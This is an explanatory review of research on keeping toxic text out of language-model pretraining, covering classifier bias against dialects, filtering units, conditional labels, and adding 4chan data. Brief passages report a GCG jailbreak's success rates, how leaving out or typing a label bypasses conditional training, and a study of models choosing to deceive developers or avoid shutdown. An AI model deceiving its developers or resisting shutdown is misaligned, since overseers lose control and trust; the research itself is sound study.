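Two out of three comments with the name are harmless, and a moderator using a threshold of 0.7 would keep them all. But a score of 0.34 is well above the thresholds of 0.05 to 0.2 that Welbl and colleagues used to filter their corpus. They point out that Jigsaw's efforts to reduce bias in Perspective focus on high scores, so filtering at low thresholds may not benefit from them.

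Dialect has a similar effect. In their sample of tweets, Perspective gave African-American English an average toxicity score of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for "White-aligned" English. It scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned ones.

### What this does to the model

Filtering leaves a model with fewer training examples of the kinds of text that the classifier scores as toxic. In Welbl and colleagues' experiments, filtering raised the loss more for African-American English than for White-aligned English. The standard model's loss was already higher for African-American English (5.53 against 4.77). African-American English made up only 0.07% of C4 documents before any of these filters.

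Filtering also created gaps between demographic groups. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about actresses. The standard model had a lower loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans than on sentences about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), but filtering increased the loss for Hispanic Americans more than for any other ethnic group.

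Loss can also hide a bias almost completely. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter lets through at least a share $\epsilon$ of the attempts in every case, the loss on a text of *n* tokens rises by at most

$$-\frac{\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

If a filter blocks 99 out of every 100 texts about actresses, the model writes about actresses a hundred times less often, but the loss on a 100-token text rises by no more than 4.6 / 100, or about 0.05. So although a large gap in loss is evidence of bias, a model with a small gap may still be biased. The proof covers only output filters, but the team warn that corpus filtering and fine-tuning raise similar concerns.

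Xu and colleagues applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium after pretraining, including PPLM, which steers the model's internal state as it writes, and further training on non-toxic comments. All four reduced toxicity, but PPLM also made the model's perplexity 2.1 times as high on harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3 times as high on harmless tweets that mention minorities.

Stronger detoxification widened the gap between the dialects. GeDi uses a second, smaller model trained on clean text to adjust the main model's word choices, and the strength of the adjustment can be set. With GeDi off, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. At a strong setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

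The team then gave crowd workers continuations of 100 tweets, half in African-American English and half in White-aligned English. The tweets were paired by meaning, so the subject matter should not explain any difference. The workers judged the detoxified models' continuations to be worse in topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in African-American English. The models tended to change the subject. Xu and colleagues worry that speakers of the dialect would have to switch to another to get useful answers.

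They expect the same bias in models that respond to labels, such as CTRL. They trained on the same collection of Jigsaw comments used to train Detoxify, the classifier that Korbak and colleagues used, so the good token in conditional training may well steer a model away from African-American English too. Conditional training at least keeps the dialect in the corpus, which should help the model understand it. Korbak and colleagues did not test this in their 2023 comparison.

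### When the remaining high scores are mostly mistakes

Classifier bias also distorts measurements of a detoxified model's toxicity. Welbl and colleagues had human raters judge 300 continuations from each model, oversampling those with high Perspective scores. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, the raters found far fewer toxic texts than expected from the scores, and the gap grew as the detoxification got stronger. After the strongest measures, most of these continuations were harmless.

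This is to be expected if a method removes real insults faster than it removes the classifier's mistakes. Suppose Perspective flags 100 of a model's texts, 80 of them correctly. If filtering removes 90% of the real insults and none of the mistakes, 28 flagged texts remain, and 20 of them are harmless. The automatic measure then shows a 72% reduction when the true reduction is 90%. After that, the easiest way to lower the score further is to stop the model from writing harmless text that the classifier flags.

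The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the standard model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. With the strictest corpus filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring continuations. The share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One member of the team read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

The raters also disagreed with Perspective about dialect. By Perspective's scores, the strictly filtered model had a toxicity probability of 0.22 after prompts in African-American English and 0.14 after prompts in White-aligned English. Raters gave its continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 samples each. The raters' judgement is open to question, since they agreed only moderately with each other and their instructions did not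 mention dialect.

### Whose names disappear

The filters in these experiments were often stricter than the ones developers use. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters used in published work on web pages collected in August 2024. They found people's names in the pages, looked up each person's gender and origin in public databases, and counted how many mentions each filter would delete. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

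| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, 0.8 or more | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Unlike Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
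| Unlike pages recommended on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers always affect women most. The difference is large for C4's word list and two of the classifiers, but negligible for Perspective, where the extra 0.02 percentage points amount to about four of the sample's roughly 22,000 mentions of Western women.

Some of the gap comes from pornography. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters deleted, but it was not in the top five in the unfiltered sample. A developer may want to delete those sentences anyway. Other deletions are errors. The Hatebase list, which is meant to detect hate speech, often matched the phrase "married to".

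What is lost depends heavily on the filter, because filters disagree about what is harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. The quality filters deleted far more text than the others and affected men more.

At these thresholds, toxicity classifiers delete less than 1% of mentions in every group, which is much less alarming than the 2021 results. But Stranisci and Hardmeier counted sentences *about* people, so they did not measure how much writing *by* minority groups, or in their dialects, the same filters would delete.

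### What developers do

Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight ways of keeping harmful text out of a corpus:

| Strategy | How it works | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authoritative sources | Use only established collections | BERT (Wikipedia and books) |
| Document seeding | Select web pages by a sign of approval, such as votes on Reddit | GPT-3 |
| Quality filtering | Delete pages unlike a reference collection | GLaM |
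| Toxicity classifier | Delete text that scores as toxic | OLMo, Qwen |
| Rules | Delete text that contains listed words or breaks other simple rules | T5 |
| Blocked addresses | Exclude listed websites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | Have people choose sources or write and rate examples | BLOOM, LaMDA |
| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own, often unpublished, policy | Gemini, Llama 3 |

Several of these filters do not target toxicity directly. Longpre and colleagues list 17 well-known models, from BERT to the first LLaMA. All of them had some kind of quality filter, but only four had a toxicity filter.

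The reports for ten models in the survey, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, mention no strategy. Other reports give little detail. Google's Gemini report mentions "safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies", and its Gemma report refers to heuristics and classifiers without naming them. For Llama 3, Meta detected toxic text without deleting it and used the information at a later stage.

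Stranisci and Hardmeier think developers are losing interest in careful corpus filtering as they rely more on post-training to reduce harm. They name the open corpus Dolma as an exception because its developers published their methods and tested their toxicity filter on several dialects of English.

Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) gives the size of its open-weight model, Beam (501 billion parameters), and of the training data (23.8 trillion tokens), but fewer details about safety filtering. It says that the company removed "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal information, but does not name the classifier, the threshold or the share of text removed. "Not safe for work" usually refers to sexual or graphic material, which toxic text such as an insult need not contain. Reflection says that future filtering will include detection for individual harms.

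Reflection describes its quality filtering in far more detail. It started with about 101 trillion tokens of general English web text. Removing near-duplicates cut this to 47 trillion, simple rules cut it to 15 trillion, and a quality classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion. Reflection also found that a widely used set of rules would have deleted 80 to 88% of the text on technical web pages it wanted to keep, so it wrote separate rules for each subject. A developer could similarly measure how much harmless text a toxicity filter deletes in each dialect.

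## Does it matter whether documents, passages, sentences or tokens are labelled?

In the 2023 comparison, filtering dropped whole documents, while conditional training labelled individual sentences. Later experiments partly separate the effect of unit size from the effect of labelling text instead of dropping it. With units of equal size, labelling reduced toxicity far more than a mild filter did, but only when the label was also present at generation. Using smaller units probably wastes less harmless text, although the strongest evidence for this comes from an experiment on medical knowledge.

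### Which combinations researchers have tested

It takes at least four models to separate the size of the unit from the treatment of bad text:

| | Bad text dropped | Bad text labelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole documents | Tested often, with filters from mild to very strict | Tried in 2023, without published figures |
| Single sentences | Tested for general ability, not for toxicity | Tested in 2023; mean toxicity score fell thirteenfold |

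Korbak and colleagues write that conditional training worked "substantially better" when each sentence or line had its own label, but they give no figures and say very little about labels for longer stretches of text.

The number of labels may explain this. The average document in the corpus has about 1,700 tokens, so labelling each sentence gives the model 70 to 85 times as many labels to learn from as labelling each document. Detoxify should also score sentences more reliably than long documents. However, document labels should have an advantage at generation, when the model gets a single label for a sample that may run to several sentences, because a document label describes all the text that follows it rather than just one sentence.

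*Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023) describes a project at the open-data group LAION that labelled longer texts. A tagging model reads about 2,000 words at a time and writes descriptive tags to go in front of them. The project then continued training existing models of 3 to 20 billion parameters on tagged text. Rallio shows that different tags can produce a helpful or an unhelpful chatbot, but does not measure toxicity.

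The other poorly tested combination is dropping single sentences. One formula covers dropping at any scale:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(x) = \sum_{i,\,j} m^i_j \, \log \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{\le i}_{<j})$$

The mask $m^i_j$ is 1 if the model should learn to produce token *j* of sentence *i*, and 0 if not. Using one mask value for a whole document is document filtering. Varying the value by sentence is unlikelihood training with the penalty $\alpha$ set to zero, which amounts to sentence-level filtering. Masking a sentence differs from deleting it only in that the sentence stays in the context, so the model learns to write the reply to an insult without learning to write the insult.

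Korbak and colleagues report no run with $\alpha = 0$. The closest is their Python task, where $\alpha$ was 0.01 and the units were lines of code. Unlikelihood training improved the style of the code only slightly, while document filtering improved it more than any other method. Dropping small units may therefore achieve little in some settings, possibly because the badly styled lines stay in the context, so the model still learns to continue badly styled files.

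Deleting sentences seems to do little harm to a model's general ability. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) built *Dolma*, a corpus of three trillion tokens, and removed web sentences that scored above a threshold on classifiers for hate and "not safe for work" content. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5 to 7.3% of the text, and a threshold of 0.0004 removed 29 to 35%. Models with 1.2 billion parameters generally did better on benchmarks after the stricter filter, but the team chose the milder one to keep enough text. By contrast, when Welbl and colleagues deleted 15% of C4 as whole documents, accuracy on LAMBADA fell slightly. The corpora and benchmarks differ, but the results are consistent with sentence filters removing less of the useful text than document filters do. Soldaini and colleagues compared the thresholds only on general ability, so their experiment doesn't show how much each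 one reduced toxic output.

### Dropping and labelling passages of the same length

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA compared dropping passages with labelling them, using passages of the same size for both. They cut a corpus of 339 billion tokens into 2,000-token passages and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. About 4% scored 0.5 or more, and 35% scored below 0.1.

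They scored passages because a document's score can misrepresent its parts. One document of about 10,000 characters scored 0.09 as a whole, but chunks of it averaged 0.24.

The team trained a standard model and three alternatives:

- **FILT** removes every passage that scores 0.5 or more and puts non-toxic passages in its place, so the amount of text stays the same.
- **MEDA** adds a score as a label. It puts "toxicity: 0.5" before 90% of the passages that score 0.5 or more, and "toxicity: 0.1" before half of those that score below 0.1.
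- **INST** uses plain-language labels, such as "This is a non-toxic post", for 90% of the passages in each of these two groups.

Passages that score between 0.1 and 0.5 have no label. Labelling passages with MEDA's two fixed values worked better than giving each passage its own score to two decimal places, which reduced toxicity probability by only 7%.

The models had 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 96 or 150 million passages. The larger set contained about 90 times as much text as the 2023 comparison by Korbak and colleagues used. The team also trained three models with 8.3 billion parameters. The table gives toxicity probability over 25 attempts at each prompt in RealToxicityPrompts. "With label" means the non-toxic label came before the prompt.

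| Parameters, passages | Standard | FILT | MEDA, no label | MEDA, with label | INST, no label | INST, with label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 357 million, 96 million | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 357 million, 150 million | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1.3 billion, 96 million | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion, 150 million | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
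| 8.3 billion, 150 million | 0.35 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.30 | 0.11 |

On average across the four smaller configurations, toxicity probability fell by 17% with filtering, 54% with MEDA and 61% with INST. Expected maximum toxicity fell by 8% with filtering and 29% with INST. Accuracy on five general benchmarks stayed within about 1.5% of the standard model's for all three methods.

This comparison keeps the unit fixed, but it is still unfair to filtering. The filter keeps everything below 0.5, whereas the non-toxic label steers the model towards text like the cleanest third of the corpus. When the team lowered the filter's threshold to 0.4 and then 0.35 for the smallest configuration, the reduction in toxicity grew from 18% to 31% and then 37%, with little change on the general benchmarks. INST achieved 59% in the same configuration. Welbl and colleagues' strictest document filter achieved about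 61% on non-toxic prompts, but it deleted 78% of the corpus. Labels may therefore be no better than strict filters at reducing toxicity, but they don't require deleting any text.

Prabhumoye and colleagues also write that their strategies work 11% better on passages than on documents. This figure comes only from filtering, which lowered toxicity probability by 16% when applied to passages and by 4.6% when applied to documents. They did not test labels on whole documents. The document filter also removed less of the corpus (2.5% of documents against 4.1% of passages) and did not replace what it removed, so the size of the unit may account for only part of the gap.

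They make a similar comparison for bias detection, in which a model sees 32 examples and then judges whether a new text is, say, lewd or an intentional insult. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random offensive text above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. Relative to a standard model, the document filter lowered the average score by 8%, while the passage filter raised it by 2.5%, MEDA by 1.4% and INST by 1.3%. The smaller standard models scored between 50 and 54%, so they could barely do the task, and changes of one or two percent are probably noise. At 8.3 billion parameters, the score rose from 54.7% to 61.0% with the passage filter and 61.7% with INST, so there is no sign that this mild filter harms recognition.

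### What happens when the label is missing

Without the label at generation, INST lowered toxicity probability by 5 to 10% in the four smaller configurations, compared with 16 to 19% for filtering. INST lost nearly nine-tenths of its average gain. For the 8.3-billion-parameter model, the reduction fell from 70% to 13%, a loss of about four-fifths.

The way INST distributes its labels suggests why some of the benefit remains. Because 90% of the toxic passages have a label, the absence of a label is itself a sign that a passage is not toxic. The following shares come from the team's published percentages, assuming that the filter's replacement passages resemble the ones it kept:

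| Toxicity score of the passage | Whole corpus | After filtering | Passages that INST leaves unlabelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.1 | 35% | 36% | 5% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 61% | 64% | 94% |
| 0.5 or more | 4.1% | 0% | 0.6% |

Without a label, a model that learned these proportions perfectly would rarely write very toxic text. It would also rarely write very clean text, because nearly all of that follows the non-toxic label in the training data. This would explain why INST without its label falls between the standard model and the filtered one.

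If this explanation is right, labelling fewer clean passages should help when the label is missing and hurt when it is present. The team varied this share, and the averages over the four configurations roughly fit:

| Share of the cleanest passages with a label | Reduction with the label | Reduction without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11% | 44% | 10% |
| 50% | 56% | 10% |
| 90% | 61% | 8% |

The differences in the last column are small enough to be chance.

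The 2023 results also depend on the label, since Korbak and colleagues put the good token in front of every sample from their conditional models. Without it, those models might show no benefit. The 1% of sentences without a label were chosen at random, so they were as toxic as the rest of the corpus, and the model could not learn anything about toxicity from a missing label.

A company that deploys the model on its own servers can add the label to every request without the user seeing it. If the company publishes the model's parameters, anyone can leave the label out. INST's labels are ordinary English, so a user could type the toxic one into a chat window, whereas Korbak and colleagues' special tokens are easier to block. The developer also has to keep using the label in later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning examples without it train the model in its unlabelled mode, where pretraining with labels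 made little difference. Filtering avoids these problems because the resulting model doesn't depend on a label.

Removing the label can even reverse the comparison with fine-tuning. Prabhumoye and colleagues compare INST with the 2022 method of fine-tuning a model on its own non-toxic text. For models with 357 million parameters and the same corpus, INST reduced toxicity probability by 60% and fine-tuning reduced it by 38%. Without its label, the same INST model reduced it by only 5%. The two sets of Perspective scores come from different dates, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 38% and 5%.

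### Labels on a small part of the corpus

Korbak and colleagues cite Google's PaLM 2 as a successful use of control tokens on a fraction of the pretraining text. It is hard to learn more from this example because, according to Soldaini and colleagues, PaLM 2 is among the models whose developers disclose "little to no information" about their training data, not even the size of the corpus.

The experiments with INST are better documented and also suggest that partial labelling can work. When only 11% of the cleanest passages had a label, labelled passages, including toxic ones, made up about 7.5% of the corpus. When the label was used at generation, toxicity probability still fell by 51 to 60% in the 1.3-billion-parameter models, compared with 63 to 64% with the usual amount of labelling. It fell by only 27 to 37% in the 357-million-parameter models, so larger models may need fewer labels.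 A developer has to score passages for toxicity before choosing which to label, so partial labelling saves little computation unless the developer scores only a sample of the corpus.

### Removing single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested the smallest possible unit. They wanted to prevent a model from learning medicine while keeping its knowledge of related subjects such as biology. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge, which their models were too small to show. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text and compared three treatments:

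1. Document filtering removes every document that a classifier marks as medical.
2. Loss masking keeps medical tokens in the context but does not train the model to predict them. This is the mask formula above, applied to single tokens.
3. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

The labels for single tokens came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into features that people can often interpret. A token was marked if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it activated one and was next to a marked token. These labels were used to train a classifier with 224 million parameters, which uses the text on both sides of a token and so can distinguish a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer.

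They measured the effect as a compute slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(L)}$$

Here *C* is the computing power used to train the filtered model, *L* is its loss on medical text, and $C_0(L)$ is the computing power an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. The model trained without medical tokens therefore predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

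Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on text with between 3 and 50% of the tokens filtered. When token and document filtering made models equally worse at predicting medical text, token filtering also did less harm to their predictions of biology text. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, but did not get noticeably worse in subjects outside biology and medicine.

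Documents are a poor unit because useful and unwanted text often occur in the same document, as in the earlier example of a clean document with one insult. Models can also learn from very short fragments. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, which learned some French from quotations in English web pages. A filter for French documents would have missed those quotations.

### Why toxicity may be different from medicine

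Earlier work, including that of Longpre and colleagues, found that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford found no such problem with medical text. After training to refuse medical questions, the model with medical tokens removed refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that this model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it has not. This does not work for toxic text, because it consists of words that the model has also seen in harmless contexts.

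Their explanation concerns recognition and refusal, not whether token filters beat document filters. They are more optimistic on that question and expect their results to extend to "fuzzy" characteristics, a term they also use for toxicity, but they did not test this.

Masking individual tokens may work less well against insults than against medical knowledge. A medical fact often depends on a few technical terms, and a model that never learns to predict those terms cannot state the fact. But an insult can consist entirely of common words, such as "nobody would miss you". Masking those words in one sentence does not stop the model from learning them elsewhere and combining them into the same insult.

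Compute slowdown is also a poor guide to toxicity. Models gain medical knowledge as training compute increases, but in the 2022 fine-tuning experiments, small and very large models were about equally toxic after standard pretraining. A 30-fold compute slowdown might therefore leave a model just as toxic.

Label errors are another difficulty. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their token labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Toxicity labels are likely to contain more errors than theirs, because people disagree more about whether a remark is toxic than about whether a word is medical. But Rathi and Radford also found that a filter with many errors can still work if it removes text aggressively and the model is large enough. In addition, a token classifier trained on labels for whole documents or sentences was only slightly worse than one trained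 on token labels, so Jigsaw's ratings, which apply to whole comments, might be enough to train a token classifier for toxicity.

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on toxicity. Its method, SLUNG, avoids training the model to produce high-risk tokens but keeps them in the context, so the model has to make sense of an insult to predict the harmless words after it. Rathi and Radford see this as a weakness of loss masking for medicine, since the model may learn something about the hidden subject, but it is an advantage for toxicity because a model that understands insults can recognise them. The paper reports that SLUNG consistently improved recognition of toxic text without making the models' own output more toxic. Like conditional training, SLUNG lets a model learn from toxic text without imitating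 it, but it needs no label at generation.

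## Can toxic text in the corpus make the finished model less toxic?

Toxic text in the corpus has made the finished model less toxic in some experiments where the model was also corrected after pretraining. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added text from the forum 4chan to a clean corpus. The base models became more toxic, but post-training brought their toxicity below that of models trained on clean text alone. The models were small, and the fine-tuning in the comparison used general data that had little to do with toxicity. For dangerous knowledge, filtering still looks like the better approach.

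### Why rare concepts are hard to suppress

Li and colleagues start from Lee and colleagues' finding that direct preference optimization (DPO) only bypasses the toxic language stored in a model. They argue that if post-training can't erase what a model has learned about toxicity, having the model learn it more clearly may help post-training target it more precisely.

Their argument depends on how a model represents concepts. Its internal state at any point in a text is a long list of numbers, which describes a position in a space with many dimensions. A concept, or feature, often corresponds to a direction in that space. Models have more features than dimensions, so some features have to share directions, at least partly. Li and colleagues measure how much feature *i* overlaps with others by its entanglement:

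$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, with length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it points the same way as another or the opposite way. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech, pushing the model's state one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from informal speech. With an overlap of 0.3, it would move only 0.3 units away from informal speech.

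Some overlap is unavoidable. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, the most entangled feature has an entanglement of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

Li and colleagues tested what happens to rare features in a tiny model with 12 features and four dimensions, for which this minimum is 0.43. Three simple processes generated the training text, each producing four distinct sequences of symbols, and the team varied how much text one of them contributed. When its sequences were scarce, their features were more entangled than the rest. As the team added more of them, entanglement fell sharply toward the other features' average of about 0.8.

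By analogy, toxicity may overlap with more common concepts in a model trained on C4, where toxic text is rare. A four-dimensional model is weak evidence for this, but studies of real models give some support. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that models are very likely to represent a type of fact as a clean direction once the things it connects appear together often enough in the training text. That study covered facts, and toxicity could be different. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) found that concepts become steerable at different points in training, as the model's internal states separate them more clearly.

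### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained it on C4 plus 4chan text, raising 4chan's share from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of clean C4 text the same in every mixture, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

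General ability hardly changed. Among models trained on equal numbers of tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was 31.2% without 4chan data, 32.8% when it made up 20% of the corpus and 31.4% when it made up 25%. Guessing gives 25%, so accuracy could not have fallen much even if the models had been damaged. The models also got better at recognising toxic statements as the share of 4chan data increased, whereas earlier researchers found that filtering made models worse at this.

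Li and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal state whether a text is toxic. They trained one for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan data than with none. This difference is small, but the number of highly accurate heads also rose, and steering uses only the most accurate ones. Of the 50 vocabulary entries closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 6 were toxic in the clean model and 11 in the one trained with 4chan data.

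These comparisons cover only the two extremes. They can't show whether the internal representation of toxicity was clearest at 10%, where steering worked best.

### Results after post-training

Activation steering changes a model's internal state while it generates text, without changing its parameters. Li and colleagues shifted that state away from the toxic direction in the 30 chosen heads, at three strengths. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and DPO. For comparison, they trained models with two labelling methods from Prabhumoye and colleagues, MEDA (numerical labels) and INST (labels in plain language).

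The table gives Perspective toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for continuations of 3,000 prompts from each benchmark. The last column is the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| Training and correction | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean data | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean data, supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 |
| Clean data, DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
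| Clean data, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean data, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| MEDA | 22.02 | 28.32 | 2.71 |
| INST | 18.99 | 30.09 | 2.73 |
| 10% toxic data | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic data, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic data, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic data, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| 10% toxic data, supervised fine-tuning | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
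| 10% toxic data, DPO | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the model trained with 10% toxic data was clearly more toxic than the clean one. After each correction, it was less toxic than the clean model with the same correction, though only slightly for supervised fine-tuning. The prompt lowered its RealToxicityPrompts score from 46.08 to 24.84 but barely changed the clean model's score, which went from 31.15 to 31.00.

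Toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan data in the corpus rose to 10%. Above 10% it rose again but stayed below the clean model's. After DPO, the best share was 10% on RealToxicityPrompts and 15% on ToxiGen. A 5% share gave about half the benefit. Li and colleagues present 10% as the best share for their small models and say that developers should find the best share for their own models by experiment.

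Stronger steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fairest comparison is between models with about the same loss. With weak steering, the model with toxic data does much better than the clean model on ToxiGen (16 against 36) and somewhat better on RealToxicityPrompts (20 against 25). With stronger steering, its advantage remains large on ToxiGen but disappears on RealToxicityPrompts, where it scores 14.28 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model scores 13.33 at a loss of 2.88. The ToxiGen advantage may persist because the probes were trained on ToxiGen statements, which would make ToxiGen an easier test if the team used the same probes for steering.

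The lowest toxicity scores come with much worse text prediction. A loss of 3.23 corresponds to a perplexity of about 25, nearly twice the clean model's 13.5.

Li and colleagues also attacked four models with GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests against the clean model and 82% against the model trained with 10% toxic data. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The difference between the two steered models is 15 requests, which could easily be chance. The strongly steered model trained with toxic data is also the worst at predicting text, so it may have failed at some harmful tasks because it is less capable.

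### Were the comparisons fair?

Using preferences in pretraining reduced toxicity more than ordinary fine-tuning did, but on only one of the two benchmarks. On ToxiGen, the labelled models, MEDA and INST, scored 22 and 19, while supervised fine-tuning and DPO on clean data both scored about 39. On RealToxicityPrompts, all four scored between 28 and 30, barely below the uncorrected clean model.

This re-run may understate how well labels work, since Prabhumoye and colleagues had used them to lower toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts by more than half. Li and colleagues describe MEDA as labelling each text with its own Perspective score, a version that worked poorly in the original experiments. If they trained the labelled models on C4 alone, they also had little toxic text to label.

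The fine-tuning baseline was weak too. Its examples were general instructions, web-based questions and code, and its DPO pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general collection of AI-rated answers. On the clean model, this DPO lowered toxicity by only 5 to 6%. Lee and colleagues' DPO, which used pairs of polite and toxic continuations, had more than halved it. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) explains why the choice of examples matters. Random harmless text may be unrelated to the prompts that provoke toxicity, so the model needs examples of harmless replies to such prompts.

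UltraFeedback can even make a model less safe in other ways. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026), the refusal rate of a model that had learned to refuse harmful requests fell by 32 percentage points after DPO on UltraFeedback.

It is therefore surprising that DPO with the same general data worked so well on the model with 10% toxic data, lowering its scores by 45% on ToxiGen and 72% on RealToxicityPrompts. Clearer internal features might explain this, but so might 4chan's recognisable style. A model could learn to treat 4chan posts as a separate kind of writing, much as conditional training teaches it to separate text labelled good from text labelled bad. Training on polite answers of any sort would then move it away from the whole 4chan style, including the insults. If this guess is right, insults scattered through ordinary web pages would help less. Adding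 equally toxic text from many sources would test this.

The experiment also provides little evidence on whether to filter an ordinary corpus. C4 is already filtered and contains much less toxic text than GPT-2's training corpus. Li and colleagues compared this unusually clean corpus with one that contained a large amount of concentrated toxic text. A developer whose corpus already contains several per cent toxic text might gain nothing by adding more.

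### Related experiments in 2026

No independent team appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment, but in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect for misalignment, meaning choices such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown. They tested models with 6.9 billion parameters on 4,174 questions that each offered an aligned and a misaligned action. Adding invented documents about misaligned AI systems, at about 1% of the training text, raised the base model's share of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%. After identical fine-tuning and DPO, however, that model made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained without the extra documents.

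Tice and colleagues offer Li and colleagues' explanation as a possible reason. But they trained only one model per condition, so chance differences between runs could also explain the result. Timing also seems to matter, because some models trained on such documents only late in training stayed more misaligned after post-training.

Documents about AI systems behaving well helped much more, lowering misaligned choices in the base model from 45% to 9%. Many of these documents describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and decides against it.

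Lu and colleagues also got good results from harmful examples that came with a judgement. They trained copies of a model with about a billion parameters on different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, then fine-tuned them all in the same way. One copy received harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. Before DPO, it refused no more harmful requests than the copy trained on ordinary web text, but its refusal rate fell by 24 points during DPO, compared with 32 for the other copy. Text about norms and values gave little or no protection.

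The protection disappeared when ordinary text followed the safety text, and was close to zero when the same 500 million tokens came after about 4 trillion others. The result therefore concerns what a model learns last, whereas Li and colleagues changed the whole training mixture. Both 2026 experiments suggest that bad examples are more useful with some indication that they are bad, which is also the idea behind conditional training, but neither shows that raw abuse is the best way to teach a model about abuse.

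### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Filtering has been more successful with dangerous scientific knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, including Korbak, removed text about biology that could help someone build a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens.

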